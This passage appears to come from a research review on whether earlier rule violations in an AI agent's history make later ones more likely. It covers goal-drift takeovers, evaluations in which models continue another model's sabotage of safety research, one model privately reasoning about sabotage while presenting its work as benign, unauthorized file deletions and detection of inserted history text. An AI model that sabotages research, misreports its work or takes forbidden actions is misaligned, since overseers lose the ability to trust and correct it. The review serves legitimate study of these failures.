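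The 0% scores are also weaker evidence because the models were run at temperature 0. At that setting, a score of 0% means that a safe option was the model's most probable answer in every scenario, but it doesn't show by how much. If a model gives the two safe options probabilities of 40% and 5%, and the two harmful ones 30% and 25%, it will pick a safe option every time at temperature 0 but a harmful one in 55% of runs with ordinary sampling. This example is extreme, but it illustrates how a harmful history could make harmful actions much more likely without changing any recorded choice. The 3% limit therefore applies to the models' top choices and not to their behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling many times at an ordinary temperature, or by recording the probability of each option where the provider reveals it.

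A violation rate of zero may also mean only that the scenario offers little temptation. In *History Anchors* the safe options are clearly worded, and the model gives up nothing by choosing them because it has no task to finish. The invoicing agent, by contrast, has a failing test that gives it a reason to cheat. An experiment on carryover needs situations in which agents sometimes break the rule even after a compliant history, so that the rate can rise or fall. If the rate after a compliant history is already zero, the experiment cannot show that an earlier violation made an agent more careful. In the dose experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was already 100% after one harmful action, so a second and third could not raise it.

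### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks, in which models had work to do and their decisions had lasting results. In the main setting, an agent manages the investments of a fictional hedge fund. Its instructions are to maximise profit, but stakeholders send messages pressing it to cut emissions instead. A drift score measures how far it has strayed from its instructions. When all the fund's money is in stocks, the score is the share held in stocks that serve the wrong goal, so 0 means full compliance and 1 means complete drift.

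The researchers first had each model run the fund from the start. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the study, drifted under the pressure. The newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning) showed essentially no drift in 30 steps. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten more steps.

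Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit. Results also varied a lot between continuations from the same model.

Models that had shown no drift of their own showed it after inheriting GPT-4o-mini's run. This is good evidence that something they inherited affects drift, but it doesn't show that the violations are the cause, because the successor also takes over the portfolio. Suppose a successor receives a fund with $80 million in low-emission stocks and $20 million in profitable ones, plus $10 million of new money each quarter. If it puts all the new money into profitable stocks and never sells the others, its drift score after five quarters is still 0.53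 (80/150), even though every purchase it made was correct.

Menon and colleagues saw this behaviour in one version of the experiment, where several models put new money in the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones. They count this as drift because the instructions explicitly told the agent to use its total budget, and because the same models recovered fully in other settings. That is a reasonable measure of whether the agent does its job. But leaving another agent's violation in place is different from committing a new one, and the score doesn't show which one happened.

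Unclear instructions also explain some of the drift. An earlier version of the prompt did not say that the stocks already in the fund were part of the budget. GPT-5-mini struggled to return to the goal under this prompt, but did so consistently once the researchers stated this explicitly. Its earlier difficulty was probably due to uncertainty about what to do with inherited stocks. The clearer prompt made at most a modest difference for most of the other models.

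The arms also differ in the messages in their histories. When an agent drifts, the simulation sends it messages that praise its change of direction. A successor therefore reads that stakeholders welcomed the drift, while a model that kept to the goal from the start receives no such praise. All the continuations in this test also began from one run of GPT-4o-mini, so that run's peculiarities could have affected every result. Using ten random seeds per model doesn't remove this problem.

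A matched control would have the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had kept to the goal. Researchers could also combine the drifting record with a compliant portfolio, and the compliant record with a drifting one. This would separate the effect of the record from the effect of the state of the environment, as Pakhomov and colleagues did with AppWorld.

Another experiment by Menon and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of past violations from the effect of the portfolio. The instructions told the agent to minimise emissions until it passed a set threshold, in a first phase of 16 or 32 steps, and then to maximise profit. A model that ran the fund from the start reached the switch holding low-emission stocks it had been allowed to buy. In the takeover version, GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and then failed to switch goals for ten more steps before a newer model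 took over. Both versions leave the model holding the wrong stocks for its new goal, but only the takeover version adds ten steps of violations.

More models drifted in the takeover version. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within ten steps. This is some evidence that the violations had an effect beyond that of the portfolio. The comparison resembles the permission control for the invoicing agent, in which the same act appears once as allowed and once as forbidden, but it is confounded because the takeover history was also ten steps longer and came from a weaker model.

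### The goal-reversal test

In the goal-reversal test, each model continued its own run, without the weaker model. Menon and colleagues had a model maximise profit for 15 steps, then, without telling it, changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions and let it continue for ten more steps. The model's purchases complied with the rules when it made them, but under the edited instructions they look like 15 steps of pursuing the wrong goal. Because the model itself produced these apparent violations, the test avoids the complication that a model might recognise an inserted step as someone else's.

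Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. With reasoning, Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so immediately. Most runs followed one goal or the other almost perfectly, with hardly any in between.

So a model's own record can be enough to keep it doing what its instructions now forbid. This doesn't necessarily mean that one violation made the next more acceptable. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that failed had missed the edit or had given the history priority over it. A model that reads 15 steps of profitable trading might reasonably conclude that its employer wants profit. The messages in the second phase also pressed for profit, against the new goal. Runs with the emissions goal and the same messages but no earlier trading would be needed to show how much the record contributed.

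Gemini succeeded here, but when it took over from GPT-4o-mini, the version without reasoning increased the drift. If Gemini had a general tendency to copy the history, it would have failed both tests. Giving priority to the system prompt, which the operator sets, also does not explain which models resist drift. When the researchers put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message, the two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, though it was among the models most prone to inherit drift.

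### Emergency-room triage

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments with an agent that orders the queue in an emergency room. Its instructions tell it to put insured patients first, while messages from the administration and patient deaths pressure it to put the sickest first. The drift score is the share of possible misorderings present in the queue. Drift here means ordering patients by medical need, which many people would consider right, so the test concerns obedience to the operator more than misconduct.

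Most models recovered much better in the queue-sorting task than in the stock-trading task. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. In the version with a change of goal, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think models recovered better mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, but they also mention run length and the models' own values as possible causes.

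The amount of inherited damage may be just as important. In the stock market, a portfolio stays as it is until somebody sells it. In the emergency room, the agent can put the queue in the right order in one step, and patients leave it all the time, so a successor inherits the record of the violations but little of their result. If the record were the main cause of inherited drift, the drift should persist in both settings. It nearly disappeared in the emergency room, which suggests that the portfolio caused much of the drift in the stock market. This evidence is weak, because the settings differ in many other ways and the triage results rest on only five seeds per experiment.

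### Continuing another model's sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied more serious misconduct. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) describes two evaluations in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. In the unprompted evaluation, the model carries out a whole research task by itself and graders look for sabotage. This evaluation builds on methods that Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied to Claude Opus 4.1 and three other models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. The newer continuation evaluation starts the model partway through a task that someone has already begun to sabotage.

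To create these starting points, the researchers had a separate model produce realistic sabotage runs, then cut them at various points. The tested model received everything before the cut as its own task history. Some histories included reasoning about the sabotage as well as the actions. Language models, with human review, graded whether the tested model then exposed and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage. A model can also do neither, for example by finishing the task without noticing the sabotage.

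Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. In the unprompted evaluation, which drew on 297 scenarios, no model attempted sabotage. The automated graders flagged a few runs, but human reviewers concluded that the graders were wrong.

Subtracting 0% from 7% does not isolate a carryover effect, because the two evaluations are not matched. In the unprompted evaluation, the model starts a task from nothing and has to devise and start the sabotage itself. In the continuation evaluation, it takes over another model's half-finished work, including any altered files, and only has to continue the sabotage already under way. When the history also contains reasoning, the model reads a plan that appears to be its own. It may be carrying out that plan, in which case the same reasoning without any earlier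 sabotage might have had the same effect.

The models also differed in how often they suspected a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model mentioned it might be in a test in 12% of unprompted runs but only 2.2% of continuation runs. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 were 16% and 3.9%, while Opus 4.6 hardly ever mentioned it in either. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the higher rates in unprompted runs would alone make unprompted sabotage look rarer than continued sabotage.

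A matched control would use honest runs by the same separate model, on the same tasks, cut off at the same points. The tested models would probably start sabotage in very few of these runs. If so, most of Mythos Preview's 7% would be due to the inherited history, and it would remain to determine how much of that effect came from the plan, the actions and the altered files.

Differences between the models' private reasoning and what they told the user suggest that the continuations were not just oversights. UK AISI compared the two in cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. Mythos Preview presented its work as benign while reasoning about sabotage in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why.

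UK AISI regards the continuation results as less direct evidence of risk than the unprompted ones, because an agent that never starts sabotaging its work will rarely find sabotage in its own history. It may still inherit some from another model when several share a project. The institute also raises the possibility that models which continue sabotage are more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover. Continuation rates would then reflect heterogeneity between models in an underlying tendency to sabotage. These evaluations can't test that idea, because no model sabotaged its work unprompted.

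### Later results

UK AISI repeated the evaluation on newer models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the results. The institute had since made its simulated environments more realistic. It also retested the older models, this time using their released versions and a very high reasoning setting.

| Model | Continued sabotage, first results | Continued sabotage, July 2026 |
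|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 0.1% |

Opus 4.7's rate rose from zero to a low level in the second test. The increase may well reflect the changed version and environments, but it shows that an exact zero should be given little weight. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 1.7%, after an even earlier version had continued sabotage in 12% of cases. Because rates can shift this much for what is nominally one model, comparisons are only safe within a single round of testing.

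In the July round, Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, which would put its true rate below about 0.5% if the samples were independent. The inherited sabotage can therefore hardly have raised Opus 5's rate by more than that in these scenarios, but it could have raised Mythos 5's rate by up to about 14 percentage points. Neither model sabotaged research unprompted, so a developer who ran only the unprompted evaluation would have seen no difference between them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, but the alignment assessment in its system card has no section on UK AISI's tests.

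All of these histories came from a separate model that the researchers had set up to misbehave. For Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic instead used real internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each session just before that action and had both models choose the next step. The models took a destructive action less than half the time. Mythos Preview did so less often than Opus 4.6, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the session.

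Because the cut comes before the destructive action, these rates measure how risky the situation already was, which is what heterogeneity would explain. Comparing them with continuations from just after the action, and with continuations in which a safe step replaces it, would show how much risk the violation adds.

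## Deleting or replacing a step in the agent's history

A researcher can insert a violation into any run, but can remove one only from a run that already contains one. Most runs that contain a violation were prone to violations from the start. Insertion and removal therefore measure the effect in different sets of runs, and can produce very different results even if both experiments are done correctly.

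### Why removal and insertion give different numbers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 800 are strict and 200 are loose. In a strict run, a violation at the first step raises the chance of a later one from 2% to 4%. In a loose run, it raises the chance from 30% to 60%. If a researcher inserts a violation at the first step of randomly chosen runs, the average effect is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30, or 7.6 percentage points.

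Suppose instead that the researcher inserts nothing, and the agents break the rule on their own at the first step in 2% of strict runs and 30% of loose ones. For each run with a violation, the researcher then compares what the agent does next with and without the violation in its history.

| | Strict | Loose | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Runs with a violation at the first step | 16 | 60 | 76 |
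| Later violations in those runs, history unchanged | 0.6 | 36 | 36.6 |
| Later violations in those runs, first violation removed | 0.3 | 18 | 18.3 |

Removing a past violation from the agent's history prevents 18.3 later violations in 76 runs, an effect of 24 percentage points. This is three times the effect of inserting a violation, because 79% of the edited runs are loose, compared with 20% of all runs.

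Both figures are correct. Statisticians call the first the average treatment effect and the second the effect on the treated. An operator considering whether to delete violations from agents' histories needs the second, because it covers the runs that the operator would edit. The first is more useful when a violation enters the history for reasons unrelated to the run, such as when another agent left it there.

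When runs are only observed, a later violation follows in 48% of those that broke the rule at the first step and 6% of those that did not, a gap of 42 points. Removing the first violation would close 24 points of this gap. The other 18 points come from heterogeneity, because the runs that broke the rule at the first step were mostly loose ones.

Removal can also give the smaller estimate. If a violation raised the rate of later violations by 20 percentage points in strict runs and by 5 in loose ones, insertion would give an estimate of 17 points and removal about 8. The two methods give the same estimate if a violation raises the rate by the same number of points in every run.

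The result also depends on whether the researcher selects runs by how they ended. In the original example, 98% of the runs with both a first and a later violation are loose, and removing the first violation lowers the rate of later violations in these runs by almost 30 percentage points.

### A permitted action that leads to a forbidden one

Tian and colleagues used both approaches. They first varied the third item in each queue, making it either an ordinary item or a look-alike. The look-alike was marked like the restricted seventh item but had a note that someone in authority had lifted the restriction. They then edited what the agent had done with the third item in finished runs.

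Besides the files to delete, the tasks included queues of refunds to approve, some above the agent's limit, and of software packages to remove, some still in use. For each item, the agent could carry out the request, skip it or ask the user. Carrying out the request on a look-alike is correct, so a history of only correct steps can still lead to a violation. The researchers call this correct-precedent generalisation.

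The table gives the violation rate at the seventh item for nine of the 13 models. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers deleted the look-alike's turn from runs that had ended in a violation.

| Model | Third item ordinary | Third item a look-alike | Share of violation probability removed by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 5.5% | 52.9% | – |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 25.5% | 47.9% | 29% |
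| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.5% | 14.1% | 47% |
| Jais-3-7B | 0.4% | 9.1% | 49% |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 0.1% | 5.3% | 68% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0% | 3.8% | 82% |

The claim that all 13 models are affected is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested some models under up to three sampling settings and reported each at the setting with the largest effect. At the one setting all the models shared, the effect was clearly above zero in eight. Of the other five, Jais-3-7B and Gemma-4-E4B had intervals that reached zero, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B had no violations at all, and the researchers tested EXAONE-4.5-33B only on the queues with an ordinary third item. There is little doubt about the effect in the strongly affected models. On new queues, it was 52 points for Nemotron-3.5 and 24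 for Qwen3.5-4B, close to the original 47 and 29.

One look-alike was enough to produce violations, and adding three more made little difference. The effect also did not fade with distance. Qwen3.5-4B broke the rule in none of 96 runs without a look-alike, in 15% of runs with one directly before the restricted item, and in 22% with one eight items earlier. In conversations, by contrast, Simhi and colleagues found that the association between turns weakened quickly with distance.

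Similarity between the earlier item and the restricted one had a large effect. Qwen3.5-4B approved a restricted $2,400 refund 14% of the time after an approved refund of $210, and 56% of the time after one of $2,150.

These experiments mostly used models with reasoning switched off, and the instructions did not state the rule behind the restriction. An agent might reasonably use its earlier decisions to work out an unstated rule. But the effect also appeared on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where the models reasoned before acting and the researchers added the rule to the written policy. The rule forbade agents from lifting a phone line's suspension after the customer's contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke it in 5% of runs after an ordinary permitted change and in 62% after correctly lifting a similar suspension.

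### Swapping, deleting and labelling

The look-alike could have its effect through the agent's action or through the note about the lifted restriction, and comparing queues doesn't show which. To separate the two, Tian and colleagues took runs in which the agent had carried out the request on the look-alike, then replaced that action with a skip or a question to the user. They left everything else in place, including the note, and had the model decide again at the restricted item.

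In all seven models of the main swap test, the agent was more likely to skip the restricted item if its earlier action had been replaced with a skip, and more likely to ask about the item if that action had been replaced with a question. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, replacing the action with a skip removed essentially all of the look-alike's effect on the log-probability of the forbidden tool call. The note therefore had little effect in these two models unless the agent had acted on it.

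The agents mainly repeat what they did with a similar item, not whatever they did last. When the researchers made the same swap at an ordinary item in a matching queue, the rate of skipping changed only about a fifth as much, so a general tendency to repeat the last action explains a small part of the effect.

These swaps are removals in the sense of the worked example, because they use only runs in which the agent took the action in question. By contrast, the 29-point effect for Qwen3.5-4B averages over all runs, including the 34% in which the agent did not act on the look-alike. If the look-alike mattered only when the agent acted on it, the effect in the runs where it did so would be about 44 points (29.2/0.66).

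Deleting the look-alike's whole turn is a cruder edit. Any deletion shortens the history, so the researchers subtracted the effect of deleting an ordinary item's turn. They also warn that they chose these runs because a violation had occurred, so the results show what the violations depended on, not how common they are. Nemotron-3.5, the most affected model, is not among the eight models with a usable result.

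Deleting the look-alike removed nearly all of the violation probability in the two smaller Qwen models, but less than a third in Nemotron-Cascade-2 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Those two broke the rule in more than a fifth of runs without a look-alike, so many of their violations would have happened anyway. This can't explain why deletion had only a partial effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had 27 violations with a look-alike and only one without. If the look-alike caused the other 26, deleting it should have removed about 96% of the violation probability, but it removed 47% (interval 28% to 63%).

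One possible reason is that the deletion left items four to six in the history. The agent handled these after it had acted on the look-alike, so that action may still have influenced them. Choosing runs that ended in a violation may also have contributed. An operator who deletes a bad step late in a run could face both problems, as well as any damage the step did to files or databases. Having the agent redo everything after the deleted step would show how much those later steps matter.

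Labeling each item as restricted or permitted removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Restating the rule reduced it less. The agents seem to have trouble applying the rule to the particular item, although the label also gives them the answer. An operator who knows each item's status could instead block the forbidden action.

When models had to give a one-word verdict before acting, most wrote that the restricted item was allowed. In one closing summary, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that two large refunds had a manager's approval, when only the first did. These results suggest that the agents misjudged the item rather than knowingly breaking the rule, but they do not show what carries over from one item to the next.

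The researchers also rewrote the history so that someone else had handled the look-alike. In six of seven models, this removed most of the effect without unwanted side effects, but the result did not carry over to a new type of task. In some models, a record of someone else's work on an ordinary item also reduced violations, so part of the improvement did not depend on who had handled the look-alike.

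A more drastic edit removes the whole history at the moment of decision. Before each release, the same model judged the item again in a fresh context, and the release went ahead only if the model still considered it permitted. This eliminated the effect in Qwen3.5-4B but left it unchanged in granite-4.2-8B, and across the models it led agents to ask the user more often.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned 11 of the models on the decisions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was hardly affected, using queues that contained both a look-alike and a restricted item. Violations almost disappeared on new queues of the same types. When the training queues had no look-alikes, granite-4.2-8B did worse than before training, avoiding a violation in only 42% of runs with a look-alike. So the effect depends heavily on training, and the rates measured in these models, all small enough to run on one graphics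 card, may not apply to others.

### How much to credit to wrongness

Without a control in which the agent has permission to take the action, researchers can mistake an effect of the action itself for an effect of its wrongness. In Nemotron-3.5, the action's own effect could be as large as 47 points.

Suppose someone inserts the deletion of a file still on hold into Nemotron-3.5's history, and the later violation rate is 55%. The effect looks like 49.5 points when compared with the 5.5% rate after an ordinary item, but only about 2 points when compared with the 52.9% rate after a permitted deletion of a similar file. If the rate were 80%, about 27 points would remain that a permitted deletion does not explain. If it were 40%, the wrongness of the earlier act would seem to have made the agent more careful.

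Tian and colleagues tested the action and a skip, both with the note, but did not test an inserted violation, which would be the action on a similar item without the note. An inserted violation could have a smaller effect than the permitted action, because the agent could not mistakenly apply the note's permission to the next item. It could also have a larger effect, if the agent infers from an open violation in its history that nobody enforces the rule. Rodríguez Salgado's harmful histories and UK AISI's sabotage histories cannot settle this, because neither set has a counterpart in which the action is permitted.

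The swaps also show that a correct action can make a later violation more likely. Skipping a look-alike is a mistake, since the restriction no longer applies and the user wants the job done, but it made the agents more likely to withhold the restricted item. Taking the correct action instead made them more likely to break the rule. An audit that looks for the first wrong step in a run would miss the cause of a violation when that cause was a correct action.

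### Wrong answers that lead to more wrong answers

In Tian and colleagues' queues, the agent repeats a particular action. A model may also pick up a more general tendency from its history, such as making mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and study it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

The running-total task was deliberately simple. On each turn, the model only had to look up one number and add it to the total. All except the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best in that test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

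Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on. The researchers controlled the share of errors in the history, so they could separate the effect of errors from the effect of length. A history without errors shows the effect of length alone.

An early error in a running sum makes every later total wrong, even if the model adds perfectly from then on. The researchers therefore scored each turn only on whether the model had added the right amount to the previous total, whether or not that total was correct. For an agent, this is like measuring the effect of the record while excluding the damage to the world. Menon and colleagues' drift score for the investment fund doesn't separate the two.

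Larger models handled long histories better. With an all-correct history, three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they too lost accuracy as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning grows with model size. This may be partly because a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose.

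The researchers chose the error rates, so this is an insertion experiment and doesn't have the selection problem of removal. The all-correct history is a removal only in a loose sense, because it replaces every earlier answer, right or wrong, in all runs. It therefore doesn't show how much a particular run would improve if someone corrected only the model's own mistakes.

Even a history of nothing but errors did not affect the Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation, and that the models may be less tied to earlier turns because their old reasoning is deleted from the history. The researchers also read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

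Gemma3 models that worked through each sum in the visible reply still became less accurate as errors accumulated, even when the injected history included matching working for each answer. Telling models to recheck the running total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

Reasoning did not give the same protection in Tian and colleagues' queues. With reasoning on, Nemotron-3.5 had a 42% chance of releasing a restricted item at least once over ten separate requests for it when a look-alike came earlier in the queue, compared with 15% when there was no look-alike. With reasoning off, the figures were 75% and 18%. Nemotron-Cascade-2 still showed the effect when it reasoned and its earlier reasoning was deleted from the history, so deleting earlier reasoning isn't always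 enough to prevent the effect.

The type of task may explain the difference. In the addition task, a reasoning model can recalculate the answer without relying on its earlier answers. When it judges whether a file may be deleted, it may treat its past decisions as evidence about how the rule works.

Sinha and colleagues also tried removing old turns. When Gemma3-12B could see only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the greater the improvement. Removing turns deletes errors but also shortens the history, so the experiment can't show which change helps. The method also works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent repairing software would lose track of what it had already tried.

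The addition experiment is good evidence that bad work leads to more bad work, but only weak evidence that the same is true of breaking rules. A model that adds wrongly has tried to do the task and failed, while an agent that rewrites a forbidden test may have done exactly what it intended. The model also can't be copying one particular action in the addition task, since every turn requires a different number.

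Later related work has studied settings closer to those of agents. Tian and colleagues cite *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan and colleagues, 2026) as finding that models imitate their own earlier responses, but note that it measured task performance, not rule compliance.

For agents, Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs for descriptions of an agent repeating its mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA resemble self-conditioning, along with 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Heterogeneity could also produce this pattern, because an agent that faces a task beyond its abilities will keep failing in the same way even if its history has no effect.

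### Asking an agent to reconsider

An agent that has broken a rule may also get a chance to correct the violation. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and vendors with the required certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. Recommending a vendor without the certificate counted as a violation.

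In one set of tests, an employee asked the assistant to double-check its recommendation. The table shows how often the second recommendation complied when the assistant had been told that a violation carried a small fine and was unlikely to be noticed. It includes the seven models whose first recommendations sometimes complied and sometimes did not.

| Model | Complied again after complying | Complied after a violation |
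|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 25% |
| Mistral Small | 95% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 14% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 90% | 0% |

Okamoto and colleagues write that models frequently correct their violations after this neutral question, but under these conditions only Kimi K2.5 corrected more than half of its violations. A blunter message, which told the assistant that the regulation requires a certified vendor, brought Gemini 3 Flash back to compliance 67% of the time and the other six models every time.

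The researchers gave each model the same request 25 times in most conditions and sorted the answers afterwards, rather than assigning the first violation. The runs behind each row of the table had the same instructions and request, and differed beforehand only in the order of the vendors, so which runs broke the rule was largely a matter of chance in how the model sampled its words. This makes it less likely that earlier differences between runs explain the large gaps. The gaps are therefore fairly good evidence that the first answer influenced the second, even though some rest on only a handful of runs.

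The sampling varied the entire first answer, including the assistant's reasons for it. The second question also concerned the same purchase as the first, so an assistant that repeats its recommendation is standing by one decision, whereas the invoicing agent makes a new decision when it rewrites a second test. The experiment would come much closer to the question about agents if a randomly chosen first answer were followed by a request about a different purchase.

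In another set of tests, the researchers varied the pressure on the assistant before its first answer. They conclude that violations committed under pressure are harder to correct, mainly because Kimi K2.5 corrected 62% of its violations after no pressure and 20% after an employee had mentioned a tight budget. But the researchers assigned only the pressure, not the violations that followed. The remark about the budget was still in the conversation when the assistant reconsidered, so it could have kept the assistant from correcting the violation even if the violation itself had no influence.

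The two figures also come from different set-ups. In the runs with the budget remark, the assistant had an extra instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked. With that instruction and no pressure, Kimi K2.5 corrected 50% of its violations, so the 20% should be compared with that figure. The 20% can only come from about six runs, because the model complied in 76% of its first answers under this pressure. Mistral Small and GLM 4.7 Flash corrected about as many violations with the budget remark as without it.

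Resisting pressure once seemed to make DeepSeek V3.2 more likely to resist it again. With the extra instruction and a small fine, the model stood by a compliant recommendation only 25% of the time when the employee said that a manager wanted the cheapest option. That rose to 95% when it had already resisted a similar message before its first answer. Few runs can have been excluded for giving in to that earlier message, since the model resisted it 92% of the time. But the second message largely repeated an argument the model had just rejected, so the effect may not extend to a new request.

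## Whether models recognise that the inserted step is not theirs

Okamoto and colleagues asked an assistant to reconsider a recommendation it had really made. In most of the other experiments, the earlier violation came from a researcher or another model, which leads to an objection:

1. Researchers insert a violation to find out how an agent responds to a violation of its own.
2. The inserted violation is not the agent's own.
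3. Models can sometimes tell the difference.
4. An agent may therefore respond differently to an inserted violation than to a real one.

A model's recognition that the inserted step is not its own is a problem for only some experiments. An agent that takes over a half-finished task inherits someone else's steps, so an inserted violation is realistic in that setting. Recognition matters when the experiment is meant to test whether an agent's own violation caused a later one, such as whether the invoicing agent rewrote the second test because it had rewritten the first.

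An inserted step can be more or less the agent's own. Text is on-policy if the tested model sampled it, and off-policy if someone else wrote or edited it. If an inserted step and any reasoning still visible to the model matched word for word what the model had produced at that point, its input would be the same in both cases and its next step would have the same probabilities. A model can therefore recognise an insertion only through a difference in the text, such as an odd phrase, an action that doesn't fit the situation or missing reasoning.

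A model's own words can be out of place when they are moved to a different prompt. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked a model to describe haggis, then put the opening words of that description after a request to think of any food. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next word and high when many words are about equally likely. On all eight topics they tried, entropy in the rest of the answer was higher after the open request than after the request that named the topic. The actions that Ning and colleagues moved from one run to another could be out of place in the same way.

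### Signs of recognition

Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five models read answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. So larger models, at least, respond differently to their own text even when no one asks them who wrote it.

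Llama-3.1-70B could also report, when asked, that someone had prefilled the start of its answer. It seems to have made this judgment only at that point, by comparing the answer with what it would otherwise have written. After the answer was complete, the researchers could still change the judgment by altering the model's stored representation of the user's request. The judgment did not depend on the internal surprise signal that affects entropy. A model might therefore react to an inserted step without being able to report it, or the reverse.

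*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured prefill awareness, a model's ability to tell inserted or edited assistant text from its own, separately from objection to harm. A model that refuses to continue a harmful text may have recognised the text as foreign, or it may simply object to harm. The researchers therefore used 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and, for each model, kept only the questions that it answered the same way every time.

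They then inserted text arguing for one of the options, in three ways:

- They started the model's reasoning and cut it off in mid-sentence. Where a provider did not allow this, they put the reasoning in the visible reply.
- They wrote the first 25 words or so of the answer.
- They wrote a whole earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice.

Detection meant that the model, when asked afterwards, answered that some of its earlier text was not its own. Resistance meant that its final choice did not follow the inserted text. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text, which the model had written itself on request, argued against its preference. The last column comes from a test in which the model first saw five of its normal answers to imitate.

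| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected | Detected after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% | 6% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% | 0% |
| Whole earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged unaltered text as not its own, a false-positive rate of 0%. Across all eight models, the three kinds of insertion and both directions of argument, detection accuracy barely correlated with resistance (0.08).

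Inserting a whole earlier reply is the closest match to inserting a violation into an agent's history. Opus 4.5 detected only 9% of these inserted replies but still returned to its own preference about a third of the time. A model that rarely detects inserted steps may therefore still depart from them.

A model may also resist an inserted text without recognising that the text is not its own. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference rather than for it, the odds that the model resisted were about 32 times as high, but the odds that it detected the insertion were only 1.7 times as high. When another model had rephrased the text, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold, while resistance changed little. So style mainly affects whether Opus 4.5 says that a text is foreign, and its own preferences mainly affect whether it follows the text. An agent that usually obeys rules could therefore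 return to obeying them after an inserted violation, even if it believes the violation was its own.

A version with questions about ethics and power-seeking supports this. When the inserted reasoning argued against its usual position, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the time, up from 49% on the harmless questions. But its detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, where guessing would score 50%. It objected that the question was loaded or that its earlier answer had been "overthought", and hardly ever suggested that someone else had written the text. It may respond to its own mistakes in a similar way.

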